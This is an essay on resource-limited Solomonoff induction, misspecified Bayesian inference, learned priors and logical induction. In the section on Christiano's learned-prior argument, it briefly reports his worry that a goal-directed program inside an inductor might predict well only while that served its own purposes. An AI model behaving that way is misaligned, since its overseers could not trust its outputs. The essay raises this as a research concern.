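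They proved that this method eventually predicts correctly if the true process is in the class, but its errors along the way can be exponentially larger than the mixture's. If the true process has a 100-bit description, the mixture's expected squared errors add up to at most 69. The corresponding bound for the single best hypothesis is on the order of 2^100, or about 10^30. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* stresses that the gap is real, because some examples reach the bound. It compares the mixture to a very large committee with weighted votes, which learns quickly even from awkward sets of hypotheses but takes more computation.

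A stricter method predicts from the length of the shortest program that outputs the data exactly. It compares the shortest program for the data so far with the shortest for the data plus one more bit. Hutter proved that this method can fail on noisy data, where Solomonoff's mixture succeeds. Program lengths are whole numbers, so its probabilities are always powers of two, such as 1/2 or 1/4, and can't approach a true chance of 0.7. Hutter doesn't claim that the method fails on data that occur in practice, and he thinks modest extra assumptions might make it work.

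These theorems all assume that the true process is in the class. In the BoMAI discussion, Cohen said that a full mixture has good loss bounds under the speed prior even though that prior gives an infinite true sequence a probability of zero. Following the single most probable hypothesis also works if the true process has some weight. But as far as he could tell, "things break" when an agent follows a single hypothesis and the true process has no weight. A time-limited inductor could easily end up in this position, because the time cut-off excludes the true process and a shortage of computing power discourages using a full mixture.

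### When the mixture itself settles badly

A full mixture can also go wrong when the true process is outside the class, despite the regret bound. According to *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, learning "may fail very badly" in that case for both mixtures and single hypotheses.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, begin their explanation with two hypotheses about a coin. One gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The coin is fair, so the hypotheses are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds for the second by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 tosses, 100 more heads than tails would be unremarkable, yet the odds would then be 2^200 to 1 in favour of 0.8. The inductor would be practically certain of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival.

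This is the weak point in treating the best approximation as the truth. If a hypothesis had generated the data, a rival would gain on it by an expected factor of at most 1 per step, so rivals would seldom get far ahead. But each of the two coin hypotheses gains on the other by an expected factor of just over 2 per toss.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main example is regression, or fitting a curve to points. In one version, a fair coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, the point has a random horizontal position between −1 and 1 and a height of zero plus noise. On tails, it lies exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and each assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, which is false because the points at (0, 0) have none. Even so, the best hypothesis is a flat line at zero, which gives the correct average height everywhere and has substantial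 prior weight.

The inductor moved most of its weight to complicated curves, even though the points at (0, 0) seem to be easy evidence for the flat line. With 100 points it still fitted a wavy curve. In a similar experiment with up to 50 separate input variables, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until it had about 100 points. It also underestimated its own errors. With 100 variables it took longer to recover, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it never would. When they made the noise the same everywhere, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked very well.

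The regret bound held throughout, and for about the first 100 points the mixture's log loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Half the points lie at position 0, where a mixture of complicated curves can predict a very narrow range of heights. This lowered the log loss more than the curves' waviness raised it elsewhere. As Grünwald and van Ommen put it, "If one is interested in log-loss, standard Bayes is just fine." The harm came from using the mixture to estimate the average height at each position instead.

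Their remedy reduces the data's influence by raising each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η below 1, called the learning rate. A hypothesis's penalty is then its length plus η times its error bits. With a rate of 0.4, the heuristic's 2,000 bits of error would count as 800. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several rates. For each one, it adds up the expected log loss at each step of a hypothesis drawn at random from the weighted class, and it chooses the rate with the lowest total. A single hypothesis can't benefit from blending, so this measure favours rates that give weight to hypotheses that predict well on their own. SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 for the curves and came close to the best possible predictions.

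Later work suggests that the remedy has limits:

- *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that if the weights settle at all, they settle on the same hypotheses with or without a lowered rate.
- *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports a result that predictions become insensitive to the rate when there is a lot of data.
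- *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that a single rate can't in general correct the stated uncertainty about every quantity in a model.
- *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one proposed way of choosing the rate, by comparing real data with data simulated from the fitted model, can't distinguish between rates in a standard regression model.

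So a lower learning rate can shorten a period of confusion, but it can't add a missing hypothesis to the class. It still has a natural interpretation for an inductor that relies on approximations. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes a method that treats the observed data as a slightly disturbed version of what the model would produce. Given enough data and a suitable prior on the size of the disturbance, this is roughly equivalent to lowering the learning rate.

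A class of programs is much less restrictive than a class of curves. It would include a short program that predicts a height of exactly zero at position 0 and noise elsewhere, which is correct in this example. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the bad kind of misspecification can't occur if every blend of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. Programs come close to this, since one program can run two others and average their predictions if the combined running time is within the limit. In the coin example, averaging 0.2 and 0.8 gives exactly 0.5. Similar trouble could still arise if the amount of noise depended on something that takes too long to compute. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

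### Two inductors that never agree

Two people could choose different limits for the inductor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines a common defence of Solomonoff induction. When critics object that the predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, defenders answer that mixtures based on different machines converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute the mixture, defenders answer that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge, so defenders who use them can't rely on convergence to answer the first objection.

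Every computable inductor gives probability zero to the Putnam sequence built to defeat it, but a second inductor may give that sequence a positive probability. The usual convergence theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, requires the two inductors to agree about which events have probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that when they don't, at least one inductor must give a positive probability to the two growing more polarised as they see the same evidence, until they disagree as much as two probability distributions can.

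Time-limited inductors could disagree because they use different machines, time limits or methods of approximation. In the three-program example at the beginning, an inductor allowed ten million steps per bit would keep the slow program C and, if C were the source, learn to predict its output perfectly. An inductor allowed only 1,000 steps per bit might never learn to do this.

One answer Neth considers is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But then they would all have to exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to assume only that the world is computable. Another answer is to claim to believe the full mixture and use approximations only for calculating. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable beliefs, since it can only represent and act on computable ones. Subjective Bayesians,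 who think that any prior reflects personal assumptions, don't need an answer, because they never expected everyone to converge.

People who want only the best predictor they can run within the time limit can accept the first answer, because they have given up on predicting every computable sequence. The regret bound also limits how much the disagreement can matter. "Maximal disagreement" here refers to predictions about the entire infinite future. A forecaster who always gives heads 50% and one who always gives it 50.1% disagree maximally, because each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other rules out, but their predictions for the next toss differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

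Suppose two inductors have different limits but both include the 5,000-bit heuristic. Each loses at most 7,000 bits over the million bits of data. An inductor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so each can do this at most 7,000 times. Both inductors must therefore favour the correct value for at least 986,000 of the million bits. If the best program they share predicts badly, the bound allows them to disagree far more often. The bound also doesn't limit how much they disagree about questions whose answers never appear in the data.

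## The view that the inductor would learn a better way of reasoning, not a theory of the world

In the example of a million bits from an instrument, the best program within the time limit is a 5,000-bit heuristic, a fixed set of rules of thumb. Another program might be able to work out such rules for itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2020 online essay that programs that can reason this way would come to dominate Solomonoff induction. The inductor would then learn about the world indirectly, by first learning a better prior than its own. This learned prior would be a program inside the inductor that weighs hypotheses and makes predictions itself.

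### Direct and indirect specification

Christiano's argument starts from a general property of priors like Solomonoff's. A prior P is universal if, for every other computable prior Q, there is a constant c above zero such that

P(x) > c · Q(x) for all data x

This restates the regret bound, since it means that P's total log loss exceeds Q's by less than log2(1/c) bits. Christiano infers that any two universal priors reach the same conclusions given enough data. With less data, the constant can matter a great deal.

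A universal prior can contain a belief about the world in two ways. In direct specification, a program describes how the world behaves and computes the observations. In indirect specification, a program sets up a different prior, and the world is then described in that prior's terms.

Christiano illustrates the difference with a clumsy programming language in which every character has to be repeated ten times. A program that takes k bits in an ordinary language takes 10k bits in this one. The alternative is to begin with an interpreter, a program that reads ordinary code and carries it out. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, repetitions included, the whole explanation takes 500 + k bits. It is shorter than the direct one when

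10k > 500 + k, or k > 500/9 ≈ 55.6

| Length in the ordinary language | Direct | Through the interpreter | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 200 | 520 | 2^320 to 1 for direct |
| 55 bits | 550 | 555 | 32 to 1 for direct |
| 56 bits | 560 | 556 | 16 to 1 for the interpreter |
| 1,000 bits | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2^8500 to 1 for the interpreter |

The detour therefore pays as soon as the data need an ordinary program of 56 bits, about as much information as seven characters of text. (If the interpreter took 500 bits before the repetitions, it would take 5,000 with them, and the threshold would be 556 bits.)

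Beyond the threshold, nearly all the weight belongs to programs that begin with the interpreter. These programs share their first 500 bits, so only the remaining bits affect their weights relative to one another. The inductor therefore predicts almost exactly as if someone had built it on the ordinary language.

The interpreter is the same kind of translation program that limits how much a change of machine can alter K, the length of the shortest program for the data. Defenders of Solomonoff induction cite this limit to argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. In this example, it hardly matters because the inductor finds an interpreter, written in its own language, for a better language.

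### From languages to reasoners

Christiano thinks a random program is a poor prior even in a good language, because an intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could still improve on it by thinking. His simplest example is "I think therefore I am". We consider only hypotheses that explain why we exist and under which our actions make a difference. This excludes the overwhelming majority of programs and leaves more probability for the real world. An agent could also think about which kinds of description make sense, instead of favoring whichever descriptions are short in a particular programming language.

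A program that contains such an agent needs bits to specify it. Christiano argues that the program still outweighs direct ones if those bits are few compared with the improbability of the data under the original prior. Suppose a simulated universe has 2^300 places from which the data might come, and only 2^80 of them contain anything that could make observations. A direct program needs 300 bits to pick out the right place, while an agent that can recognize observers needs only 80. That saves 220 bits, so an agent that takes several thousand bits to specify would also have to save bits in many other ways. Christiano's conclusion depends heavily on the length of the shortest capable agent, which he does not estimate.

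He adds that the two routes are not sharply distinct. In the example, a simulation with an added routine for recognizing observers would already do a small part of what the agent does.

Christiano says our own belief is closer to the direct version, since we think the universe is simple and lawful, not a hypothesis in the mind of an agent with a prediction problem. He takes the inductor's preference for the indirect version as a sign that it has the wrong prior. He also worries that a goal-directed program might predict well only while doing so served its purposes, which is a separate question from whether the inductor would learn it.

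### What a time limit adds

Without a time limit, a learned prior competes with the world simulation, which in the running example is only 1,000 bits long and never makes a mistake. A time limit rules out the simulation, because it has to carry out all 10^40 steps regardless of the data. A reasoner can decide in each case how much to compute. It could predict ordinary tides by adding up waves, and simulate the water around one harbor when the town plans a breakwater. It might not need a simulation to predict the output of a quantum computer that factors large numbers. If the two primes appeared earlier in the data, it could recognize their product and predict that the machine, if it works, will print those primes.

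Christiano made the point about length in the online discussion of Cohen's BoMAI. Suppose that physics takes n bits to specify, and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. An inductor that finds the approximation directly has to specify all N bits, whereas a reasoner that deduces it from physics needs n bits plus its own length.

For example, suppose the data come from many instruments, each with its own 5,000-bit heuristic, and a reasoner takes 20,000 bits plus 1,000 for the laws of physics. For four instruments, the heuristics take 20,000 bits in total and the reasoner takes 21,000. With a fifth instrument, the heuristics take 25,000 bits and the reasoner still takes 21,000.

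Wei Dai gave an analogy in the same discussion. A robot is stranded on a planet without technology, and we want the shortest program that will eventually get it to another star. Dai thought this would probably be a general intelligence that wants to reach a star, or has some other goal that requires interstellar travel. To leave the planet, the robot would have to solve many problems as they arise, including by inventing new algorithms. A program containing all those solutions would also work, but it could be much longer than the code for the intelligence that found them. Dai doubted that there is a fast classical approximation to quantum physics in general, but he thought that there are probably tricks for approximating particular things, such as parts of a human mind, and that an intelligent program could discover them.

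Cohen had several answers. If physics has a good fast approximation, he expected it to have a concise mathematical description, shorter than a description of a world whose inhabitants would discover it. A program could also specify the approximation without describing any inhabitants, as the best model of the laws of physics that runs within a certain number of steps. That specification is hardly longer than the laws themselves.

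A blind search for a 5,000-bit program may need 2^5000 trials, which add 5,000 bits under Levin's rule, so the search saves nothing over writing the program out directly. The reasoner therefore has an advantage only if it finds approximations much faster than a blind search would. Christiano asked Cohen for a short, efficient search procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat. Cohen thought a powerful heuristic search might be one, since many algorithms useful to people have short descriptions, but he had no particular algorithm in mind.

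Cohen also argued that general systems are slower at any given task than systems built for it, so a reasoner that carries out a prediction method will lose to a program that contains only the method. Christiano replied that a reasoner could write the method as new code and hand control to that code, which would then run at full speed. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this. The programming language C, for instance, has no built-in way to run a string of text as fast as a compiled program. Christiano agreed that his reply works only for some universal machines.

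The outcome also depends on how the inductor penalizes computation. Suppose the reasoner needs 10^12 steps to derive one 5,000-bit heuristic. A cut-off at 10^15 steps allows this without penalty, and Levin's rule adds about 40 bits. At one bit per million steps, however, the derivation adds a million bits and saves 5,000. Under that rule, the inductor would do better to store the heuristic unless deriving it took fewer than five billion steps. Christiano accepts that a steep enough penalty might exclude reasoners, and he thinks the penalty would have to be steeper in a world whose physics takes more computation.

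### What a learned prior would contain

In Christiano's example, the reasoner discovers the standard model of particle physics and then uses it to design prediction algorithms. These run fast but are complicated because they contain many approximations. The reasoner judges an approximation partly by working out how well it should match the underlying physics, without waiting for data to test it. The approximations are reusable, since one method for calculating the flow of water works for every harbor.

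It would also need to handle uncertainty about logic. Solomonoff's formula treats every program's output as known, but a limited reasoner often doesn't know what follows from its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its world has to update its beliefs with limited resources and while uncertain about logical facts. They present this as an unsolved problem for designers of agents, so the idea that a learned prior would contain a solution is only an inference. The inductor would favor any program that handled this uncertainty well, if one fits within the limits, but nobody has shown how long or how slow that program would be.

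The argument for limiting how much an inductor thinks comes from how people reason. *Against strong bayesianism* (2023) argues against treating the ideal Bayesian reasoner, who weighs every hypothesis by the rules of probability, as a model for thinking in general. A literal-minded character called Alice tries to behave more like the ideal, and a Bayesian called Bob keeps telling her to stop. He tells her not to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, because her time is limited, and not to keep track of very weak evidence, work out her probabilities to many digits or insist that each hypothesis describe the entire universe. The essay is about people, but a program with a time limit has the same reasons to save effort. It would have to estimate before each calculation whether the answer was likely to improve its predictions.

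The argument for causal structure is the most tentative. A program that represents how a wall blocks moving water could predict the effect of the town's breakwater. But the inductor would favor such a program only if the data contained many changes of that kind, and might not if the record covered a single unchanging harbor.

### Laws as parts of the reasoner

The laws of nature seem to be short, which is a reason to think the inductor would learn a theory of the world after all. In the hypotheses of *Efficient Induction*, a program states a law only once, however large the universe is. If the law takes 1,000 bits, a 20,000-bit reasoner that adds it grows by only 5%, and can then use it for tides, eclipses, chemistry and anything else that appears in the data. A reasoner without it would have to learn each subject separately. If that adds 250 bits of prediction error per subject, the extra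 error over four subjects equals the length of the law.

A law is also more flexible than a stored approximation. Readers of *Efficient Induction* discussed the motion of three bodies under gravity, a problem with no simple general formula. A program can calculate the motion in small time steps, to whatever accuracy is required. Longer or more exact forecasts need more precise arithmetic and perhaps smaller steps, because errors accumulate. A reasoner can therefore use Newton's law of gravity to make approximations ranging from quick and rough to slow and accurate, while a formula fitted to past positions provides only one approximation and may fail when a fourth body comes near.

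Human scientists show that such a reasoner is possible. They can't simulate a grain of salt exactly, even with computers, yet they discovered quantum mechanics. They tested it on systems small enough to calculate, such as the hydrogen atom, and used it to derive approximate methods for larger ones. Most physicists believe it governs the grain of salt too. So a time limit that rules out running a theory on the whole universe doesn't stop a reasoner from discovering and using it.

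In Christiano's own example, the reasoner first arrives at the standard model. It beats a direct list of approximations because it can deduce the approximations from those n bits of physics. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore also expect the inductor to learn a theory of the world, as one part of a program that reasons.

It is less certain how much of the true theory the reasoner would learn. It can shift weight between two candidate laws only if it can work out, within its time limit, a prediction on which they differ. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict different orbits for Mercury, and people could calculate the difference by hand. Two theories about distances far too small to measure might give the same answer to every question the reasoner has time to answer. It would then have to choose between them by simplicity, and it might do just as well with neither.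 It could hold accurate theories of atoms, fluids and planets without an exact theory of the universe.

People also reasoned long before they had modern physics. Sailors predicted tides from experience for centuries before Newton explained them. An inductor could similarly learn general methods of reasoning first, from a modest amount of data, and find deep laws much later, if at all.

### When representing a theory counts as believing it

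The inductor assigns weights to programs, and a program that contains a theory differs from one that runs it. If a cut-off excludes the simulation of a quantum universe, the inductor gives that simulation zero weight, but it may give nearly all its weight to a learned prior that assigns quantum mechanics a probability of 99%. Whether the inductor believes quantum mechanics depends on whether we mean the weight of the simulation or the probability assigned by the learned prior.

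The second number is the one that matters for predictions. The learned prior can use the theory to predict that a large quantum computer would work, and the inductor will then make the same prediction. This would fill a gap Manfred found in his proposal for approximate induction, in which an agent that switched to a rough model no longer represented its belief in the exact laws.

For a program to believe the theory in the way that a physicist does, the equations have to influence its predictions in many different situations. If an experiment contradicted the theory, the program's predictions in those other situations should change as well. A program could store the text of a physics book without ever using it, but that wouldn't be enough for belief, and every unused bit would halve the program's weight.

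A set of equations is arguably not a complete hypothesis. In Solomonoff's sense, a hypothesis must give a probability to every possible observation, and the equations of quantum mechanics give none until somebody adds a starting state, a place for the observer and a method of calculation. *Against strong bayesianism* treats this as a reason to reject the ideal as a guide, because people always work with incomplete hypotheses and, by the strict standard, would have no beliefs about physics. Either way, the learned prior as a whole still assigns probabilities to the data, and it can fill the gaps in the theory with estimates.

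The essay's other main example raises a doubt about judging beliefs by predictions alone. Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, is a gigantic lookup table. If the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years, the machine will act like a superintelligence for that long without thinking. A table could also contain correct predictions about every quantum experiment, but few people would say that it believed quantum mechanics. A time-limited inductor is unlikely to contain such a table, because its length would give it almost no weight. Short programs have to produce many different predictions from little code, and one way to do that is to use a theory.

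### Rationality as search

The essay compares Solomonoff induction with Blockhead because neither reasons. An ideal inductor simulates every possible universe and discards those that disagree with the data. Any reasoning that takes place is inside the programs it runs.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar point in *when does rationality as search have nontrivial implications*. Many theories of ideal reasoning begin with a set S of strategies that an agent could carry out. They then define a rule R that searches all of S and follows the strategy that has performed best, or a weighted average of the strategies. R performs well because it can use everything in S. But R usually takes more resources than any strategy in S, so no agent that could follow those strategies can follow R. In Solomonoff induction, S contains everything computable and R is uncomputable.

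Any agent we can build is a single member of S. Averaging over models and preferring simple ones may be excellent ideas, but if a computer can carry them out, some program in S already does. According to nostalgebraist, R therefore describes only the additional benefit of doing these things on a scale no agent can manage. Saying that a good practical strategy approximates R is also misleading. Without consulting anyone, a strong chess player makes nearly the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and weighs their advice by past results.

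The argument applies to an inductor with a time cut-off. In an earlier example, such an inductor ran about 10^30 programs for 10^15 steps each, which took 10^45 steps. One program within the limit might average a thousand models of 10^12 steps each, and it would count as one of the 10^30 hypotheses. The formula for the mixture describes what 10^45 steps can achieve but contains no method for using 10^15 steps well. As Christiano says, anything the inductor learns about using them well has to come from inside its programs. So nobody can work out from the inductor's definition alone what a learned prior would contain. Christiano's claim that the learned prior would be a goal-directed agent needs further evidence about which programs are short and fast.

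A reader objected that Solomonoff's mixture does belong to the set it searches. The set can include all the priors that a computer can approximate from below. The mixture is one of them, and it does at least as well as any other, up to a constant. This is a good defense of the full mixture, but it fails for the time-limited versions. A time-limited inductor takes longer to run than the limit it sets for its hypotheses, and Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the speed priors.

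Other readers gave examples of practical searches. An ideal chess program would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but a real one can play well by looking a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning. Some machine-learning methods also search over designs for learning systems by testing a small sample. nostalgebraist replied to the chess example that there are many ways to approach the same ideal, and some work far better than others when cut short. For example, the first ten terms of Leibniz's series for π, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − …, add up to about 3.04, while the first term of a series found by Ramanujan already gives 3.1415927. Both series converge to π, so convergence can't explain why Ramanujan's is more useful after a few terms.

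In the same way, many programs might come close to ideal induction if they had unlimited time, but that doesn't determine which of them predicts best in 10^15 steps. nostalgebraist adds that practical knowledge usually comes before theory. People used Occam's razor long before Solomonoff, and nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian principles.

Another reader was unsure whether to start from the ideal and keep what one can of it, or to start from something that works and add to it, but thought it promising to describe human reasoning as Bayesian reasoning with limited computation. People would update their beliefs in the standard way but also add and remove hypotheses, by rules that still have to be formalized. A person who had given the right answer a low probability could then explain that they hadn't thought of it. A learned prior that worked like this would include rules for thinking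 of new hypotheses as well as ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Giving the inductor the better prior

Christiano concludes that we should give the original system a prior so good that no program inside it can gain by using a different prior. In the interpreter example, this means building the inductor on the ordinary language. A direct explanation then takes k bits, and one that starts with an unnecessary interpreter takes more.

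Replacing a clumsy language is easy compared with supplying good judgment. Christiano's proposal for doing this, called learning the prior, replaces program length with human opinion. Suppose that we have a very large record of past questions x with their answers y, and want answers to new questions of a different kind. Let Z be a document of background material, such as forecasting methods, assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is, and they also predict the answer to each question on the assumption that Z is true. The best Z is the one that minimizes

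−log2 Prior(Z) − the sum of log2 P(y | x, Z) over the past questions

As in the earlier sections, the penalty is the bits for a hypothesis plus the bits for its errors, but both now come from human judgments. Each judgment concerns one question, so no single person has to read the entire record. People then use the chosen Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a neural network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network has to generalize only between questions from the same pool, and the step from old questions to new ones depends on what people believe.

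*Notes on Learning the Prior* examines the proposal and finds serious difficulties. To compete with a network trained directly on the record, Z would have to contain about as much knowledge as that network. Christiano first imagined Z as a huge library that a second network would produce piece by piece on request. He later came to expect that Z would instead have to resemble the internal structure of the directly trained network. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Z will probably end up as the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Finding Z might then amount to making a trained network understandable to people, which is itself a research problem.

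People may be able to use Z even if they can read only small parts of it. For example, someone who has to name the breed of a dog needs only the pages on similar dogs. Judging whether the whole of Z is plausible is much harder, because people would have to know how its statements depend on one another. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, if they are independent, but 0.99 if they are all true or all false together.

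*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probability of a whole set of statements can't always be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of them. The example starts with three statements about one roll: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 1 or 4. Any two are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If we replace the last statement with "2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true at once.

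Irving also showed why Z might not divide into separate topics. A language model can produce a long series of sentences that begins with a remark about huskies and ends with one about tomatoes, changing so slightly at each step that there is no natural place to draw a boundary. Irving has suggested looking for weaker assumptions and a better understanding of when they fail. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats this as a real research problem but leaves open whether the approach is worth pursuing. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher who has worked on the idea, said she didn't think anyone had a version that would work.

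Another difficulty is that the formula above selects only one Z, the document with the lowest penalty, although Christiano wrote that he wanted a full range of weighted possibilities. Following only the best hypothesis is risky when no hypothesis is true, and any document people could write is likely to contain mistakes.

The people who judge Z also have limited time to think, so a program that reasoned for longer, or more skilfully, might still find a better prior and outperform theirs. Christiano's standard partly allows for this, since it asks only that the outer prior be as good as possible given the limits of the learning process. In the interpreter example, anyone can check that standard by comparing two lengths. To check it for a prior made of human judgments, we would have to know how much a program within the time limit could gain by further thought, and no one knows how to calculate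 that.

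## The view that induction should not need a complete true hypothesis

Solomonoff induction uses complete hypotheses with known outputs, whereas scientific theories leave many observations unpredicted and have consequences that nobody has worked out. Some researchers think a theory of induction should allow for such theories from the start, instead of relying on the inductor to find a program that does. Kosoy argues in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) that realizability is often unrealistic because it requires an environment simpler than the observer. A very complicated environment may still have some simple features, and Kosoy thinks a forecast has to capture those.

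An account of induction that doesn't assume a true hypothesis needs another standard for good predictions. One proposal is that nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the predictions.

### Beliefs as market prices

Suppose we know that a computer is running a program that prints the 87,653rd digit of π, but we haven't had time to work out the digit. More calculation would give us the answer without any further observations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a way to assign sensible probabilities before the calculation is finished.

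"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the inductor's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems day by day. Traders see the prices and place orders, and the computation each trader uses on day n must be bounded by a polynomial in n. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

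For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 20, the trader has paid $10 for 20 shares that are now worth $20, and has never had more than $10 at risk. Each later share adds 50 cents of profit, so the total profit is $60 after another 100 days and keeps growing. This can't happen in a market that meets the criterion, so the price must rise towards a dollar.

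Some statements refer to their own price, such as one that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. They raise the same problem as Putnam's sequence, since any definite price seems to be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can set its price there.

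Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market meeting the criterion eventually learns patterns in the output of slow programs before those patterns are proved. Suppose a program takes enormously long to run and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. A statement about its output is quick to write down, even if checking it would take centuries. Eventually, by day n, the market gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, and its probabilities for the three outputs add up to about 1. A simulation of the universe is also a slow program, so a logical inductor could come to believe regularities in its output after checking them on inputs small enough to calculate, without running it on larger ones.

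If a pattern is too hard to find, the market uses frequencies instead. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any other price. More generally, if the market keeps giving statements a probability of about 80% and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

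The proportion of true statements doesn't always settle. For example, statements could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a remote digit of π determining whether each block is entirely true or entirely false. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should give every statement 50%. After a block of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements so far have been true, and a later false block reverses this. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to the right value.

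The market can make these predictions without containing a theory of what it predicts. It prices the claim that a digit of π has a particular value at 10 cents because no fast trader has found a better price. On any day, the inductor's beliefs are prices attached to statements. Those statements can include laws of physics, and the criterion then makes the prices of their consequences consistent with one another. But an inductor can be well calibrated about many claims even if none of its statements explains them.

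The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is computable, but they describe it as ultimately impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to spend computation on. Its guarantees hold in the long run, but the bounds on how long that takes are poor. A stricter limit on the traders would make the inductor faster but less able to detect patterns. In the limit of infinite computation, its probabilities do at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant, but a user with limited time can't reach that limit.

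### The best estimate a fast reasoner can make

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel worked on another standard, which compares a predictor with its rivals on average over many questions. Let f(x) be the answer to question x. A fast algorithm P is an optimal predictor if, for every other fast algorithm Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + δ

where "fast" means polynomial time and δ shrinks towards zero as the questions get larger. Suppose that f(x) is 0 or 1 and takes too long to compute, and that no fast algorithm predicts it better than chance. Then always answering 1/2 is optimal, with an average squared error of 1/4. For a fast reasoner, 1/2 is the right probability, although the answer is already fixed.

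In a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, the predictor sees the string that a randomly chosen program has printed so far and predicts the next bit. The program may have more time than the predictor. The definition of success can therefore include slow universes that the predictor does not have to run, as it does in AIXItl. One way to look for such a predictor is to run many random programs, record their output, and keep the fast algorithm with the smallest error on those records. This search has to run the slow programs that the predictor avoids.

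The average error can also be small when the predictor fails completely on one program. A program of 1,000 bits makes up about one in 10^301 of the random programs. If it generates our universe, a predictor could be wrong about every bit we observe and its average error would rise by no more than 10^(−301). The guarantee limits the error on our data only once δ is smaller than that.

### A law for half the data

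Consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the odd-numbered bit before it, such as 00 11 11 00 11. The odd bits may be anything, including readings from a process that takes 10^34 steps per bit to simulate. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Many scientific laws have this form. A chemist who weighs a sealed flask before a reaction can use the conservation of mass to predict its weight afterwards, without knowing what is in the flask.

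Hutter had asked whether Solomonoff induction learns such rules, and experts failed to settle the question for six years. The usual guarantee doesn't apply, because there may be no program that generates the odd bits. Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the mixture is normalized, which seldom matters. Some programs stop printing, and in the unnormalized mixture they keep part of the probability, so the chances of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than one. This version never becomes reliably certain of the even bits on at least one sequence that obeys the copying rule. Solomonoff's normalized version, which leaves those programs out, learns the rule whatever the odd bits are. It also learns every other computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and is never wrong when it does.

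In the proof, a program that breaks the rule must first break it at some particular place, so it in effect specifies both that place and the data up to it. As the data grow, the combined weight of these programs becomes negligible compared with the weight of all the programs that fit the data.

The proof is for the full mixture. In a time-limited mixture, a law that covers half the data can lose to a program that is mediocre on all of it. Suppose a rival program gives every bit that occurs a probability of 90% and doesn't know the copying rule. A complete hypothesis based on the rule has to say something about the odd bits too, so it gives each of them 50%. For every pair of bits, its odds against the rival change by a factor of

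(0.5 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.62

If the rule starts with 1% of the weight and the rival with 99%, the odds after 100 pairs are about 10^23 to 1 against the rule. The inductor then assigns 90% probability to the correct value of each even bit, although the rule has predicted every one of them with certainty.

The remedy is to let the rule make no prediction for the odd bits. Kosoy notes that, for next-bit prediction, this is a known setting in machine learning called "sleeping experts". When a hypothesis makes no prediction for a bit, the inductor leaves its weight unchanged and forms the forecast from the others. The rule is now compared with the rival only on the even bits, so each pair of bits multiplies the odds in the rule's favor by 1/0.9. The odds are about even after 44 pairs and 380 to 1 in favor of the rule after 100. By then the forecast for the even bits is above 99.9%, while the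 forecast for the odd bits is still the rival's 90%.

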